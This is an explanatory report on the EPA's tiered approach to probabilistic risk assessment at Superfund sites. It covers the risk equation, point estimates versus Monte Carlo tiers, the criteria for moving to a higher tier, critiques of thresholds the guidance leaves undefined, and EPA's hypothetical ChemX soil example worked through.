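# The tiered approach to probabilistic risk assessment at Superfund sites

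## How Superfund judges the risk at a contaminated site

Superfund is the United States federal programme for cleaning up land and water contaminated with hazardous substances. Congress created it in 1980 through the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. At each site, EPA estimates how much harm the contamination could do to people and wildlife and decides whether to order a cleanup. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), Volume III Part A, sets out the tiered approach to probabilistic risk assessment, a procedure for deciding how elaborate that estimate needs to be. Every assessment starts with a single risk figure. Analysts move on to computer simulation, and then to more complex models, only if the extra work could affect the decision about the site.

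### From discovery to decision

Citizens, state agencies and EPA's regional offices report contaminated sites. As EPA's *About the Superfund Cleanup Process* explains, the agency first looks into a site's history, tests its air, water and soil, and scores the site on the Hazard Ranking System. A score of 28.50 or more makes the site eligible for the National Priorities List, which covers the most serious sites that need long-term cleanup.

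Once a site is listed, it goes through a remedial investigation and feasibility study. The investigation collects data on the waste and the risk it poses, and the feasibility study develops and compares possible cleanups. According to EPA's *Superfund Remedial Investigation/Feasibility Study (Site Characterization)*, the two run at the same time so that field data shape the options. EPA then publishes a proposed plan, takes public comment and sets out its choice in a record of decision. Design and construction follow.

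The risk estimate comes from the baseline risk assessment, which EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Part A* defines as an analysis of the health effects to expect if nobody does anything about the site. The federal regulation *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy*, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), requires this assessment. It also requires the agency in charge to develop a no-action alternative, or a "no further action" alternative where some cleanup has already taken place, so the options always include doing nothing more, along with an estimate of the risk.

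The working rule for deciding whether to clean up a site dates from a memorandum that an EPA assistant administrator sent to the regional offices, *Role of the Baseline Risk Assessment in Superfund Remedy Selection Decisions* (Clay, 1991). Under this rule, a cleanup is generally warranted where a highly exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk is above 1 in 10,000 under either current or likely future land use. Below that figure, EPA generally takes no action unless the site could cause illnesses other than cancer, threatens the environment, or exceeds a chemical standard such as a federal drinking water limit.

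Clay treats 1 in 10,000 as an approximate threshold. EPA may accept a slightly higher risk on site-specific grounds. It may also act on a lower risk, but the record of decision must then explain why. Clay gives uncertainty in the results as a reason for acting on a lower risk, but he also lists remaining uncertainties among the conditions that may justify accepting a risk of around 1 in 10,000. The risk manager, the official or team that makes the site decision, therefore has considerable discretion.

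Once EPA has decided to act, the regulation gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as the point of departure for setting cleanup goals. It generally treats exposures with risks from there up to 1 in 10,000 as acceptable. The risk manager compares a site's risk estimate with a level of concern, which usually lies within this range or at the top of it. For example, an estimate of 6 in 100,000 exceeds a level of concern of 1 in 100,000, even though the estimate is below Clay's usual trigger for action.

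Risk is only part of the choice of remedy, because EPA compares the alternatives on nine criteria. A remedy must protect health and the environment and comply with the applicable legal standards. EPA then balances long-term effectiveness; the reduction of toxicity, mobility or volume through treatment; short-term effectiveness; practicability; and cost. It also considers whether the state and the community accept the plan.

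EPA does not always wait for the full estimate, so a longer analysis need not delay all protection. Clay allowed early and interim actions, such as removing a hot spot or containing a plume of polluted groundwater, before the baseline assessment is complete, as long as there is enough information to show a potential risk and a need to act.

### The risk equation

Every tier uses the same basic arithmetic. For a chemical that people swallow, the assessor first works out an average daily intake:

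I = (C × CR × EF × ED) / (BW × AT)

The table explains the symbols for the case of drinking water. The concentration is invented; the other inputs are EPA defaults.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Concentration of the chemical in the water | 0.10 mg per litre |
| CR | Contact rate, here the water a person drinks | 2 litres per day |
| EF | Exposure frequency | 350 days per year |
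| ED | Exposure duration | 30 years |
| BW | Body weight | 70 kg |
| AT | Averaging time, for cancer 70 years × 365 days | 25,550 days |
| I | Intake, the result | 0.0012 mg per kg of body weight per day |

(EPA's first chapter writes CDI, for chronic daily intake, in place of I, and IR, for ingestion rate, in place of CR.)

Cancer risk is the intake multiplied by a slope factor:

Risk = I × CSF

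The cancer slope factor (CSF) measures potency as the added lifetime risk of cancer for each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, on the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose at low doses. With an invented slope factor of 0.05, the example dose of 0.0012 gives a risk of 0.0012 × 0.05, or about 6 in 100,000.

For illnesses other than cancer, the assessor instead averages the intake over the length of the exposure, then divides it by a reference dose, a daily amount that EPA considers safe. The result is a hazard quotient, and a value above 1 is a cause for concern.

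### High-end and average exposure

People take in different amounts of a chemical, but the equation uses only one number for each input, so someone has to choose whose exposure to calculate. Superfund decisions are based on the reasonable maximum exposure (RME), the highest exposure reasonably expected at the site. It should be well above the average but still possible.

In the traditional method, an assessor combines high-end and average inputs. Among the defaults in the table, two litres of water a day, 350 days a year and 30 years in one place are high-end values, and 70 kg is an average body weight. Setting every input at its maximum would describe a person who probably does not exist.

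Since 1992 EPA has also recommended an estimate for average exposure, which it calls the central tendency exposure. If the typical resident drinks 1 litre a day and moves away after 10 years, the risk is a sixth of the earlier figure, or about 1 in 100,000. The difference between the two estimates gives a first, rough indication of how much exposure varies among people at the site.

Assessors treat the concentration separately because they sample only some of the water or soil. They use the 95% upper confidence limit on the mean, which is set high enough that, under the method's assumptions, it would fall below the true mean only about one time in twenty. For example, if ten water samples have a mean of 0.08 mg per litre and a standard deviation of 0.035 mg per litre, the standard formula for small samples (Student's t) gives an upper limit of about 0.10 mg per litre, which goes into the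 equation. Assessors use the same limit for both the high-end and the average estimate because it accounts for limited sampling and doesn't depend on how people behave.

### Variability and uncertainty

The confidence limit and the drinking rate illustrate the difference between uncertainty and variability, on which the whole guidance depends. Variability is real difference between people, places or times. In EPA's example, about half the people in a population drink more than 1 litre of tap water a day and only a tenth drink more than 2. A bigger survey would describe that spread better but would not reduce it. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge, for instance about how much locally caught fish people eat near a polluted river, and further study may reduce it.

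EPA sorts uncertainty by where it arises:

- in a parameter, as when a few soil samples have to stand for a large area
- in the model, as when an equation leaves out an important variable
- in the scenario, as when the assessor misses a route of exposure altogether

The same data can reflect both variability and uncertainty. A survey of the hours that workers spend indoors shows how the workers differ, but because it covers only some of them, the true average remains uncertain.

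A point estimate is a risk figure calculated from one fixed value for each input, and its uncertainty is mostly described in words. The report might note that few soil samples were taken and that the true risk could be higher or lower. A point estimate doesn't give the probability that a resident's risk exceeds the level of concern. It also doesn't show where the reasonable maximum exposure (RME) figure falls in the range of risks across the population. EPA says that it could be at the 90th percentile, the 99.9th or some other percentile.

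### Monte Carlo sampling

A probabilistic risk assessment replaces at least one of the fixed inputs with a probability distribution and produces a distribution of risk, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a random value from each input distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. In EPA's illustration, the first pass might represent someone who drinks 2 litres a day and weighs 65 kg, and the second someone who drinks 1 litre and weighs 72 kg. Each pass represents a virtual person, and together they form a virtual population, which the analyst can use to estimate, for example, the share of people whose risk exceeds 1 in 100,000.

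A case simple enough to solve without a computer shows what the distribution adds. Let only the drinking rate vary in the example above and keep everything else fixed. Risk is then proportional to the litres drunk. On the national distribution that EPA quotes (lognormal, with a median just under 1 litre a day), the risk works out as follows:

| Percentile of the population | Risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|
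| 50th | 3 |
| 90th | 6 |
| 95th | 7 |
| 99.9th | 17 |

The point estimate of 6 in 100,000 is at about the 90th percentile. EPA has the risk manager choose the RME from the 90th to 99.9th percentiles, called the RME range, and recommends starting at the 95th. The choice of percentile also affects the decision here, because the 95th percentile is below 1 in 10,000 and the 99.9th is well above it. EPA advises caution at the high end of the range, where estimates are less certain and can shift from one run of the simulation to the next.

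When several inputs vary at once, the point estimate may fall at quite a different percentile, and the point estimate and the probabilistic assessment can support different decisions about the same site. EPA does not treat such a disagreement as proof that either method is invalid. But the disagreement matters for a procedure that begins with the point estimate, because an assessor who stops there never learns which percentile it represents.

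In human health assessments, the simulation may vary only the exposure inputs. EPA discourages site-by-site distributions for toxicity because it considers a national consensus necessary for each chemical, so the slope factor remains a single number no matter how uncertain it is. This restriction does not apply to assessments of risk to wildlife.

### Where the tiers came from

The starting point was EPA's 1989 *Human Health Evaluation Manual*, a volume in the same series. EPA intended the manual for all human health risk assessments in Superfund investigations. It set out the point estimate method but also stressed the importance of assessing variability and uncertainty.

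Interest in simulation grew during the 1990s. EPA's regional offices in Philadelphia (Region 3) and Denver (Region 8) issued their own guidance on Monte Carlo methods in 1994 and 1995. The National Research Council, which advises the federal government, published *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* in 1994. EPA credits that report with raising awareness of the need to quantify and communicate uncertainty.

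The tiered approach became agency policy on 15 May 1997. EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) accepts Monte Carlo analysis as a viable tool, given adequate data and credible assumptions, and bars staff from rejecting an assessment merely because it uses the method. The agency did not want probabilistic analysis everywhere, and the policy places it within a tiered approach that moves from simpler to more complex analyses "as the risk management situation requires". The policy also lists eight conditions for an acceptable analysis. For example, analysts should document their methods well enough for others to reproduce the results, account for correlations between inputs, and report point estimates alongside the distributions where possible.

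A Superfund workgroup developed a procedure from that sentence. EPA announced a draft for public comment in February 2000, outside experts reviewed it at a workshop in November, and the final text is dated 31 December 2001.

### Legal force and present standing

The 2001 guidance states in its disclaimer that it is not a regulation, that it cannot bind EPA, the states or the companies concerned, and that EPA's decision makers may depart from it case by case. The binding rules are in the statute and the regulation. The regulation requires a baseline risk assessment and sets the risk range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. Its eCFR text, current to August 2026, also contains the general idea behind the tiers, that the scope and detail of the analysis should suit the complexity of the site's problems.

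EPA does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance. The agency's web page for *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* was last updated in September 2025, and it still offers the document for download with no notice of a replacement.

In 2001 EPA expected to put a companion workbook of case studies and examples, Volume III Part B, online "in the near future". EPA probably never published it. In May 2009 the agency's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund Volume 3 Part A* page listed every chapter and appendix of Part A but no workbook, and the 2025 page does not list one either (the "Part B" in its menu belongs to Volume I). The closest equivalent may be *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014), a white paper from EPA's Risk Assessment Forum, not the Superfund programme.

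## What triggers a move to a higher tier, and who decides

Tier 1 produces a point estimate. Tier 2 usually produces a distribution of risk from a one-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, a single simulation that normally covers only variability. Tier 3 uses more advanced methods, such as a two-dimensional analysis, which repeats that simulation with many different values for the uncertain inputs and so puts confidence limits on each percentile. A site does not have to go through all three. After each round of analysis, the risk manager decides whether the results can support a decision about the site. If they can't, the manager decides whether the benefit of further work would justify the effort. EPA calls this stage the "scientific/management decision point" and gives the criteria for it in Chapter 2 of the 2001 guidance.

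### When the analysis can stop

In Tier 1 the risk manager compares the point estimate with the level of concern and considers how much confidence to place in it. If confidence is high, the manager can decide on no further action when the estimate is clearly below the level of concern, or go straight to choosing a remedy when it is clearly above. Contamination above a national standard can justify a remedy by itself, so a finer risk estimate may make little difference.

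EPA's example of an insufficient result is a risk estimate between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 in which the manager has low confidence. Many results could fit that description, since the range spans a factor of 100. Clay's rule would generally mean no action at such a site, so the practical concern is that the true risk is above 1 in 10,000.

EPA recommends a simulation only if the results may influence the decision, so a borderline estimate and low confidence do not justify one on their own. If a responsible party has already agreed to remove all the contaminated soil, for example, a distribution of risk would not change what happens to the site, however uncertain the point estimate. Decision theorists can quantify the benefit of learning something before deciding (the value of information), but a risk manager applying the tiers can judge this informally.

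The manager may also want a higher-tier analysis to find out which percentile the point estimate represents. If the estimate is within the acceptable range, EPA says that a decision to take no further action may be stronger when a simulation places the estimate at the 99th percentile, provided that confidence is high and the risks at the lower percentiles of the RME range are below the acceptable range. A higher tier can also help the manager set the cleanup goal, because a point estimate far above the level of concern can show that a site needs cleaning up without showing how clean it has to be.

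Confidence is harder to judge than distance from the level of concern. In Tier 1, the upper confidence limit covers only the average concentration. For inputs such as intake, duration and toxicity, assessors often choose values that are more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. Tier 2 describes variability much better, but EPA still expects managers to judge their confidence in a single simulated distribution in a qualitative or "semi-quantitative" way. Confidence limits on the whole distribution are available only in Tier 3, so a manager who stops at Tier 1 because confidence is high has to make that judgement without them.

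### When a simulation is not enough

In Tier 2 the risk manager compares the level of concern with the RME range, or with a single percentile chosen from it. The analysis can stop if the result is clearly above or clearly below and confidence in the distribution is high. EPA gives three grounds for finding the results insufficient:

- The RME range is close to the acceptable range of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, and confidence in the distribution is low.
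- Uncertainty is high, and more than one input seems to contribute heavily to it.
- The point estimate differs significantly from the simulation. EPA expects it to fall between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, so a figure outside that range may need further investigation.

Having several uncertain inputs is the clearest reason to go to Tier 3. In Tier 2, the analyst explores uncertainty by rerunning the simulation with different fixed values for an uncertain input. Testing a low, a middle and a high value takes three runs for one input, but covering every combination for four inputs takes 81. A two-dimensional analysis handles all the uncertain inputs together.

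If a point estimate falls outside the expected percentiles, the assessor should recheck the inputs. The cause may be the fixed values, the distributions, or the truncation limits, which are the minimum and maximum values the analyst allows in a distribution. Correcting them could resolve the discrepancy without a move to Tier 3. When the RME range is close to the acceptable range and confidence is low, EPA advises "appropriate steps" to raise confidence, which could mean collecting more data or using a more advanced model.

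In the earlier drinking water example, the RME range spans 1 in 10,000, so a manager who doubted the distribution would have good reason to continue the analysis. A manager who had settled on the 95th percentile, which is below 1 in 10,000, might well stop. The choice of percentile therefore affects both how much analysis a site gets and how protective the decision is.

The third tier is the highest. If its results are still insufficient, the team looks for data gaps or tries another advanced method. Any new data go into the point estimate and the simpler simulation as well as the advanced model. EPA says this work should continue until the risk manager can make a sufficiently informed decision.

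### The five ecological cases

EPA gives a more concrete version of the rule for wildlife, because the assessor has two toxicity benchmarks. The no-observed-adverse-effect level is the highest dose at which researchers saw no harm, and the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level is the lowest dose at which they saw harm. The assessor also has two exposure estimates, one average and one high-end.

The hazard quotient is exposure divided by a benchmark dose. It is highest when the high-end exposure is divided by the no-effect dose, and lowest when the average exposure is divided by the lowest-effect dose. EPA describes five illustrative cases, labelled A to E. In case A the whole exposure range is well below both benchmark doses, and in case E well above both. In cases B, C and D the exposure range overlaps the gap between the two doses or falls inside it.

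The figures in this table are invented. The no-effect dose is 10 mg per kg of body weight per day, and the lowest-effect dose is 50 mg per kg per day.

| Case | Average exposure | High-end exposure | Lowest quotient | Highest quotient | Would a simulation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | Probably not; the risk is low |
| B to D | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | Possibly |
| B to D | 20 | 40 | 0.4 | 4 | Possibly |
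| B to D | 30 | 80 | 0.6 | 8 | Possibly |
| E | 100 | 250 | 2 | 25 | Probably not; the risk is a definite concern |

A simulation is most likely to affect the decision when the highest and lowest quotients fall on opposite sides of 1. If both are below 1, even the most pessimistic combination of estimates gives no cause for concern, and if both are above 1, even the most optimistic combination gives cause for concern.

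EPA allows exceptions at the extremes, such as case E, where a simulation may still be useful if uncertainty is high and a realistic cleanup goal is hard to work out. The simulation can also help show where the risk drops to an acceptable level with distance from the worst contamination.

This is much closer to a numerical test than the human health version is, although EPA still wants the result to be "clearly" on one side before the manager rules out a simulation. The test also depends on the doses used in the original toxicity studies. If those doses were far apart, the gap between the two benchmarks is wide and more sites will fall into the middle cases.

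The first simulation for a middle case can be fairly simple. EPA suggests preliminary distributions built from much the same information as the point estimates, with the mean set at the average value and the 95th percentile at the high-end value. The team can then decide whether better data would be worth collecting. The simulation supplements the required point estimates but does not replace them.

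### The decision cycle

At each decision point, the risk assessor reports the results and the risk manager decides whether they are sufficient. Besides the science, the manager considers agency policy, cost, schedule, feasibility and the concerns of the people affected.

If the results are sufficient, the site leaves the tiered process and the agency completes the remedial investigation and feasibility study. Otherwise the team works through a cycle of tasks, which EPA sets out in a flow chart:

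- discuss the sensitivity analysis, which shows the inputs that most affect the result
- identify gaps in the data
- talk to stakeholders, who may have information about the site
- discuss whether a probabilistic assessment, or a more advanced one, would help
- revise the workplan
- collect additional data

The manager can then have the team refine the analysis in the current tier or move to a higher one. Suppose that the point estimate of risk for a polluted river is just above the level of concern, and the sensitivity analysis shows that the most important input is the amount of fish people eat. A survey of local anglers might show that they eat far less than the assessor assumed. The revised estimate could be clearly below the level of concern, and the assessment could end at Tier 1 without any simulation. If the estimate stayed near that level, the manager would have better data for a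 Tier 2 analysis.

Teams can also borrow a method from a higher tier. After Tier 1, for example, they might use geostatistics, a Tier 3 method that accounts for where each sample came from, to improve the upper confidence limit on the average concentration. They can then use the improved limit in a Tier 2 simulation. EPA considers it far more important for the team to deliberate and document its reasoning than to keep each tool in its assigned tier.

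### Uncertainty that nobody can reduce

If analysis had to continue until confidence was high, it might never end at some sites. EPA's example is how much soil people swallow. The available data may come from a few small studies, and a new study may be too expensive, too slow, or too hard to carry out in a way that would reduce the uncertainty.

An assessment can sometimes move beyond Tier 1 even when data are scarce. The analyst can give an input a preliminary distribution, such as a triangular one with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and test how much that choice affects the risk estimate. If the input has little effect, the poor data should not affect the decision and the process can continue. If it has a large effect, the assessor should say so at the next decision point, and the manager may decide to collect more data.

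When the uncertainty can't be reduced, EPA accepts that the manager may need to leave the tiered process. The probabilistic results may still affect which percentile the manager chooses for the RME, or lead the manager to give more weight to the point estimate.

Giving more weight to the point estimate is questionable because it may rest on the same poor data. In its ecological chapter, EPA acknowledges that when analysts have to assume an input distribution, the probabilistic results share the uncertainty of the point estimate. EPA adds that a quantitative analysis of uncertainty may be most helpful when data are limited or absent.

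The two chapters can be reconciled. A distribution of variability needs evidence about how people or animals differ, whereas an analysis of uncertainty can begin with an expert's credible upper and lower bounds. But a manager who read only the second chapter might stop for lack of data at a site where simple bounds would be informative. An outside reviewer of EPA's later papers made a related argument, in comments published by EPA (2014), that how much data an assessment needs depends on the method. With probability bounding (calculating limits on a distribution instead of a single curve), the reviewer argued, an analyst can work with whatever data are available.

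### Who does what

EPA uses the title "risk manager" for the remedial project manager who runs the work at a site, for a site partnering team, and for senior staff such as branch chiefs and division directors. The decision to stop could therefore rest with a project manager at one site and a division director at another.

Before anyone starts a probabilistic assessment, EPA wants to see a workplan. Its regional offices should generally refuse a probabilistic analysis unless the regional risk assessor and the remedial project manager have approved a plan for it. Among other things, the plan should cover:

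- the value that the analysis could add
- whether the sampling is adequate
- the models and input distributions
- the software, including its random number generator
- the schedule

A move to a higher tier requires a revised plan. If the project manager is also the risk manager, that person both decides that more analysis is needed and helps approve the plan for it.

A responsible party may propose a probabilistic assessment and carry it out. EPA's legal agreements and orders should require the party to submit a workplan before it starts. The party should also give EPA its computer code or spreadsheets so that EPA can check the results, and EPA may bring in outside specialists for the review. But EPA's *Peer Review for Superfund Probabilistic Risk Guidance* (2000), which announced the outside review of the draft guidance, described probabilistic analysis as "not a requirement" at Superfund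 sites.

Members of the public, tribal governments, and state and county agencies can comment and supply information, but they don't make the decision. EPA recommends a stakeholder meeting once a Tier 2 analysis is ready for review. It also warns project managers that people who comment on a simulation may submit their own, which the agency may have to consider in its response.

Managers may influence the decision before anyone asks for their approval. Eastern Research Group's *Summary Report of the Meeting to Peer Review EPA’s Draft Report* (2010) covers a meeting at which five outside experts discussed EPA's draft papers on the agency-wide use of probabilistic methods. EPA staff told them that risk assessors did not seem actively resistant to these methods but gave managers what they wanted within the limits of time and money. One reviewer also said managers were the source of reluctance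 to use the methods. If they were right, an assessor who thinks a simulation would help may never propose it to a manager who is comfortable with a single number.

### The dispute over undefined thresholds

EPA does not say how far below the level of concern an estimate must be to count as "clearly" below, how near counts as "close", or how much confidence counts as "high". When it announced the November 2000 peer review, EPA said the reviewers would look at clarity of implementation as well as the science, but the final text, issued a year later, gives no numbers for any of these terms.

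Two managers could therefore both follow the guidance and treat the same result differently. Suppose both have a point estimate of 6 in 100,000 and a level of concern of 1 in 10,000. One sees that the estimate is 40% below the level of concern, regards the high-end inputs as cautious enough, and stops. The other sees an estimate well inside the acceptable range that rests on ten water samples, and asks for a simulation.

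There is a good case for leaving this to the manager, because a fixed margin would mean different things at different sites. An estimate at half the level of concern might be secure where hundreds of samples agree and exposures are well understood, but very insecure where the main input is a guess. A sensible margin would have to widen with uncertainty, which the Tier 1 analysis does not measure well. Sites also differ in the cost of further analysis and the damage a wrong decision would do.

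EPA defends flexibility on the grounds that sites raise a wide range of issues and that documented deliberation matters more than fixed tools. Documentation gives outsiders some protection, since they can challenge a written reason even where there is no numerical standard. That protection is limited, because EPA lists how tiering decisions are made only as an example of what the administrative record (the official file supporting the site decision) may include.

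The 2010 reviewers supported the tiered approach overall, but several criticized how EPA's later papers presented it. According to Eastern Research Group, one reviewer objected that the papers had tiers for risk assessment but none for decision-making. Another said that without an explicit decision model covering cost, time and resources, managers could only guess at the value of a probabilistic analysis. A third disagreed and thought it possible to discuss such an analysis without framing it as a decision problem, as managers arguably do already. These comments concerned the agency-wide drafts, but the complaint about guessing also applies to the Superfund rule, which requires a manager to judge whether more analysis may influence the decision. The second chapter gives no method for making that judgment.

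Some reviewers also objected to leaving probabilistic work until late. One wanted quick, rough uncertainty analyses at the beginning, using data from similar problems, so that later decisions would be based on some evidence. This would help with the weakest part of the Superfund rule, because the manager would have at least a rough measure of confidence before deciding whether to stop. It would also reduce the difference between Tier 1 and Tier 2.

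Decisions to move to a higher tier may be inconsistent, although the evidence is indirect. EPA staff told the 2010 meeting that uneven use of probabilistic methods across the agency had prompted the new papers. They said uptake was slow because managers and assessors were comfortable with single-number methods and could finish them on time, so undefined thresholds may have contributed little.

A regional office's attitude toward simulation could also decide a close case. *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, guidance from EPA's Philadelphia office, advised against making simulation the sole or even the primary method, but called it clearly superior to the qualitative procedures then in use for uncertainty and variability. This is compatible with the national guidance, which also keeps the point estimate, but an office that takes this position may need more persuading that a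 borderline site warrants a simulation.

The undefined terms also leave room for bargaining. A responsible party facing an expensive cleanup has a reason to argue that the point estimate is too uncertain and to offer a simulation. A party whose point estimate is slightly below the level of concern has no such reason, even though its estimate may be just as uncertain. If managers mostly respond to requests, extra analysis will tend to go to sites where it could reduce a cleanup, and estimates that understate risk will get less attention.

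EPA seems to have been aware of part of this problem, since it warns in the ecological chapter against using a probabilistic assessment simply to generate an alternative risk estimate or cleanup goal. Eastern Research Group reports that reviewers also raised concerns that these methods can obscure decisions in adversarial settings and that people may see them as easy to manipulate. One reviewer, however, thought the methods could narrow a dispute, because once the parties see that many inputs hardly affect the result, they can leave disagreements about those inputs unresolved and concentrate on the few that matter.

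The workplan offers the best protection against bargaining, because the parties have to settle the methods and input distributions before they see the simulated risks. A project manager could also write site-specific thresholds into the plan. For example, the plan could require the parties to stop if the 95th percentile of simulated risk is below half the level of concern, and to collect more data or move up a tier if it falls between half and twice that level. Neither the agency nor the responsible party could then redefine "close to the level of concern" after seeing the result.

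## The guidance's own example, worked through

In Chapter 3 of the 2001 guidance, EPA takes a hypothetical site through the first two tiers. The site is a 100-acre former federal facility that will become a wildlife refuge. A spill of an invented chemical, ChemX, affected 5 acres, and the risk manager has to decide whether the soil will be safe for refuge workers.

A made-up site can show how EPA meant the procedure to work, in particular what EPA meant by an estimate "close" to the level of concern, but not how often a simulation changes a decision or what a simulation costs. The example also can't show whether either tier is accurate, because a made-up site has no true risk to compare the estimates with.

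### The soil samples

EPA divides the site into two exposure units, which are areas where a person moves around and contacts the contamination. A fishery biologist works in one, the spill area, and an ornithologist works in the other, the remaining 95 acres. ChemX causes cancer, and data on other illnesses are lacking. The level of concern is a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000.

The assessor has 35 samples of surface soil, with these concentrations of ChemX in mg per kg:

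| | Inside the spill area | Outside the spill area |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 15 | 20 |
| Lowest | 57 | 149 |
| Median | 743 | 926 |
| Mean | 2,372 | 1,247 |
| Highest | 21,296 | 3,943 |
| 95% upper confidence limit on the mean | 8,444 | 2,303 |

One of the 15 samples from the spill area, at 21,296 mg/kg, makes up about 60% of their summed concentrations. The other 14 have a mean of 1,020 mg/kg, lower than the mean outside the spill area, so apart from that one sample, the spill area looks no more contaminated than the rest of the site.

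EPA calculates the confidence limit by Land's method, which is for lognormal data (many low values and a long tail of high ones). In a bulletin on the concentration term, EPA (1992) gives the formula:

UCL = exp(m + s²/2 + s × H / √(n − 1))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the n samples, and H comes from a published table. For the spill area, m is 6.61, s is 1.45 and H is about 3.5. The first two terms give about 2,100 mg/kg, which is near the sample mean. The last term, which allows for the small number of samples and their wide scatter, multiplies that figure by about four.

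### Tier 1

The assessor puts the limit into the risk equation with high-end values for most of the other inputs. For soil that the fishery biologist swallows, the calculation is:

Risk = (8,444 × 0.000001 × 100 × 225 × 25) / (70 × 25,550) × 0.055 = 0.000146

The biologist swallows 100 mg of soil a day on 225 days a year for 25 years and weighs 70 kg. The factor of 0.000001 converts milligrams of soil to kilograms, and 0.055 is the slope factor for ChemX. The resulting risk is 14.6 in 100,000.

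Skin contact adds to this risk. The calculation assumes 3,300 square centimetres of exposed skin, with 0.2 mg of soil on each square centimetre, and that the skin absorbs a tenth of the chemical. This is equivalent to 66 mg of soil a day, so the risk is 66% of the risk from swallowing soil, or 9.6 in 100,000. Breathing in dust adds about 1 in 100 million. The total is 24 in 100,000, which is 2.4 times the level of concern.

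With average exposure, the biologist stays 5 years instead of 25 and swallows a quarter as much contaminated soil, and the total risk is much lower, at 1.5 in 100,000. For the ornithologist, who works outside the spill area, only the contaminant concentration differs from the biologist's high-end inputs. The ornithologist's risk is 6.6 in 100,000, about a third below the level of concern.

The manager accepts the result for the outside area, and the analysis there ends. Inside the spill area, the estimate is "close to the level of concern" and may not be sufficient for a decision. At a meeting, stakeholders worry about the risk to workers and about the damage a cleanup could do to habitat and jobs. They expect the point estimate to be on the high side because it uses default inputs. They doubt that all the defaults fit the site, but don't know which ones matter most. The team concludes that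 it can't improve the point estimate without more data and that a simulation may influence the decision, so it moves to Tier 2.

### Tier 2

For the preliminary simulation, the analyst leaves out inhalation, keeps the concentration at 8,444 mg/kg, and replaces most of the other inputs with distributions. Soil ingestion ranges from 0 to 100 mg a day, with values near 50 most likely. The amount of soil on the skin is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.2 mg per square centimetre. Job tenure has a mean of 11.7 years, based on national figures.

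EPA ran 10,000 iterations with Latin hypercube sampling, a version of Monte Carlo that spreads the draws evenly across each distribution. That was enough to keep the 95th percentile stable to within 1%. The table shows the results of this run and of a second run that used new data on years in the job, both in cases per 100,000.

| | Preliminary run | Refined run |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 5.7 | 6.7 |
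| 90th percentile | 13 | 16 |
| 95th percentile | 16 | 21 |
| 99th percentile | 24 | 32 |
| 99.9th percentile | 39 | 53 |
| Point estimate | 24 | 31 |

The Tier 1 point estimate matches the 99th percentile of the preliminary run because it combines three high values that few simulated workers have at once. It uses the largest soil ingestion and the most soil on the skin that the distributions allow, along with a time in the job that only one worker in twenty would exceed.

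The analyst then ranks the inputs by their rank correlation with risk, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for an input that has little effect on risk. Years in the job has by far the strongest correlation, at 0.86, followed by soil ingestion at 0.30, body weight at −0.28 (a heavier person gets a smaller dose per kilogram), and soil on the skin at 0.15.

The RME range in the preliminary run is 13 to 39 in 100,000. The team considers this close enough to the level of concern to justify further work. It collects data on years in the job because this input matters most and the data are feasible to get. In a survey of 20 workers, the mean is 14.0 years and the range is 3.0 to 44.2. When the team fits a distribution to these answers, the 95th percentile of risk rises from 16 to 21 in 100,000. The point estimate rises to 31 in 100,000, which implies that the assessor replaced the default of 25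 years with about 32, the 95th percentile of the fitted distribution.

The team now considers the results sufficient, because the 95th percentile is above the level of concern even with site-specific data. It decides that more data on soil ingestion are not worth collecting. The stakeholders and the remedial project manager choose to remove the surface soil from the 5-acre spill area and cover the refuge area with clean fill before construction starts.

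### The same caution above and below the threshold

EPA doesn't comment on how the example turned out, so the criticisms below are this report's own analysis. They use rescaled versions of EPA's figures.

The manager judged one area's estimate, at 2.4 times the level of concern, to be close to that level and moved the area on to Tier 2, but accepted the other area's estimate as sufficient although it was only a third below the level. The accepted estimate was proportionally closer, because it would have had to rise by a factor of 1.5 to reach the level of concern, while the other would have had to fall by a factor of 2.4.

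EPA justifies stopping by calling the point estimate outside the spill area "protective". This reasoning is sound. If an assessor has deliberately chosen inputs that overstate risk, a result below the threshold is reassuring because the true risk is probably lower still. A result above the threshold deserves a closer look because the excess may come from the choice of inputs.

But the argument depends on the inputs being cautious, and nobody had tested that when the manager stopped. The team learned only by simulating the spill area that the point estimate was near the 99th percentile. It also learned that one supposedly cautious default, 25 years, was too low, because the survey led to a figure of 32.

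That finding could apply to the ornithologist too. If ornithologists stay as long as fishery biologists, the point estimate outside the spill area rises from 6.6 to about 8.5 in 100,000, and the margin below the level of concern shrinks from a third to about 15%. Scaling the refined simulation to the lower concentration gives a 95th percentile of 5.7 in 100,000 and a 99.9th percentile of about 14. The decision to stop therefore holds at the 95th percentile, EPA's recommended starting point, but not at the 99.9th, the top of the RME range. EPA says teams should revisit point estimates when they collect new data, but the team in the example revisits only the estimate for the spill area.

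The survey is weak evidence that workers stay in the job longer than the national figure of 11.7 years. One of the 20 workers had stayed 44.2 years, and without that person the mean would be 12.4 years. The rise in the 95th percentile may partly reflect which workers were sampled. But the stakeholders had expected the defaults to overstate risk, and checking the first one raised the estimate.

### What Tier 2 added

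The simulation supported the same decision as Tier 1. The point estimate was above the level of concern, and so was every percentile in the RME range, before and after the survey.

The team might reasonably have stopped after the preliminary run. The lowest figure in the RME range was 1.3 times the level of concern, but the team did not regard that as clearly above it. Later it accepted a 95th percentile of 2.1 times the level of concern as a basis for action, although 2.4 times had seemed too close to that level at Tier 1. The team accepted the lower figure because it had become more confident in the data, but the example gives no measure of that confidence.

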